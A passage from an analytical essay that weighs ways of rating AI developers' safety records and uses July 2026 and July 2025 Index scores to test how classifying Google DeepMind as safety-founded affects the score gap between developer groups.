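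A graded score avoids a sharp cut-off, can go up as well as down, and lets a developer that wasn't founded for safety earn credit. But a single number depends heavily on what goes into it. In the July 2026 Index, Google DeepMind's grades for risk assessment (C+) and information sharing (B-) are worth 2.3 and 2.7, an average of 2.5. Its grades for existential safety (D) and governance (C-) are worth 1.0 and 1.7, an average of 1.35. Google would look like a fairly good developer to someone who mainly wants to know what it tests and publishes, but a poor one to someone who asks who could stop a dangerous project and what the plan is for AGI.

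The third option is to give a separate label for each kind of decision:

- **Research:** Strong, because the lab has kept a team working on AGI risk for years.
- **Releases:** Mixed, since the lab adds safeguards but is not known to have refused a release.
- **Military contracts:** Weak, because Google decides and has dropped the founders' condition.
- **Staff speech:** Mixed, since researchers publish a lot but many have signed away the right to criticise the company.

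This is the most useful of the three. A researcher considering a job on the AGI safety team and an official worried about military AI have different questions, and an average wouldn't help either of them much. But this approach makes companies harder to rank, and the categories are not entirely separate. If Google gave the safety team too few chips, for example, that budget decision would damage the lab's research record even if nobody at the lab had changed their mind about safety.

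### How much one classification changes a comparison

Anyone studying whether safety-founded developers behave better has to decide whether to count Google DeepMind as one. The July 2026 Index can be used to check how much that decision matters. Its nine overall scores are Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

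With Google DeepMind included, the safety-founded group averages (2.66 + 2.28 + 2.01) ÷ 3 = 2.317, and the other six average 0.753. The gap is 1.56 points, roughly the difference between a C+ and a D-.

Google DeepMind's score lies between those of the two groups, so moving it to the second group instead raises both averages, the first to 2.470 and the second to 0.933. The two increases nearly cancel out, and the gap is 1.54. For the same reason, leaving Google DeepMind out altogether gives the largest gap, 2.470 − 0.753 = 1.72.

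The table repeats the calculation with other sets of companies and with the scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025.

| Scores used | Google DeepMind counted as safety-founded | Counted with the others | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, all nine developers | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| July 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.49 |
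| July 2025, all seven developers | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| July 2026, all nine, with xAI counted as safety-founded | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

Safety-founded developers score higher in every version, whether or not Google DeepMind is counted among them. In the 2025 scores, moving it to the other group makes the gap very slightly larger. The classification matters more among the five developers in the second row, because one score has more effect on a smaller group.

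Google DeepMind's own score is closer to those of the safety-founded developers. It is 0.46 below the average for Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.69 above Meta, which scored highest among the other developers. This fits the idea that DeepMind's origin still has some influence, but there could be other explanations, such as the lab's more capable models.

Classifying xAI changes the result much more. With Google DeepMind in the safety-founded group, adding xAI cuts the gap from 1.56 to 1.13.
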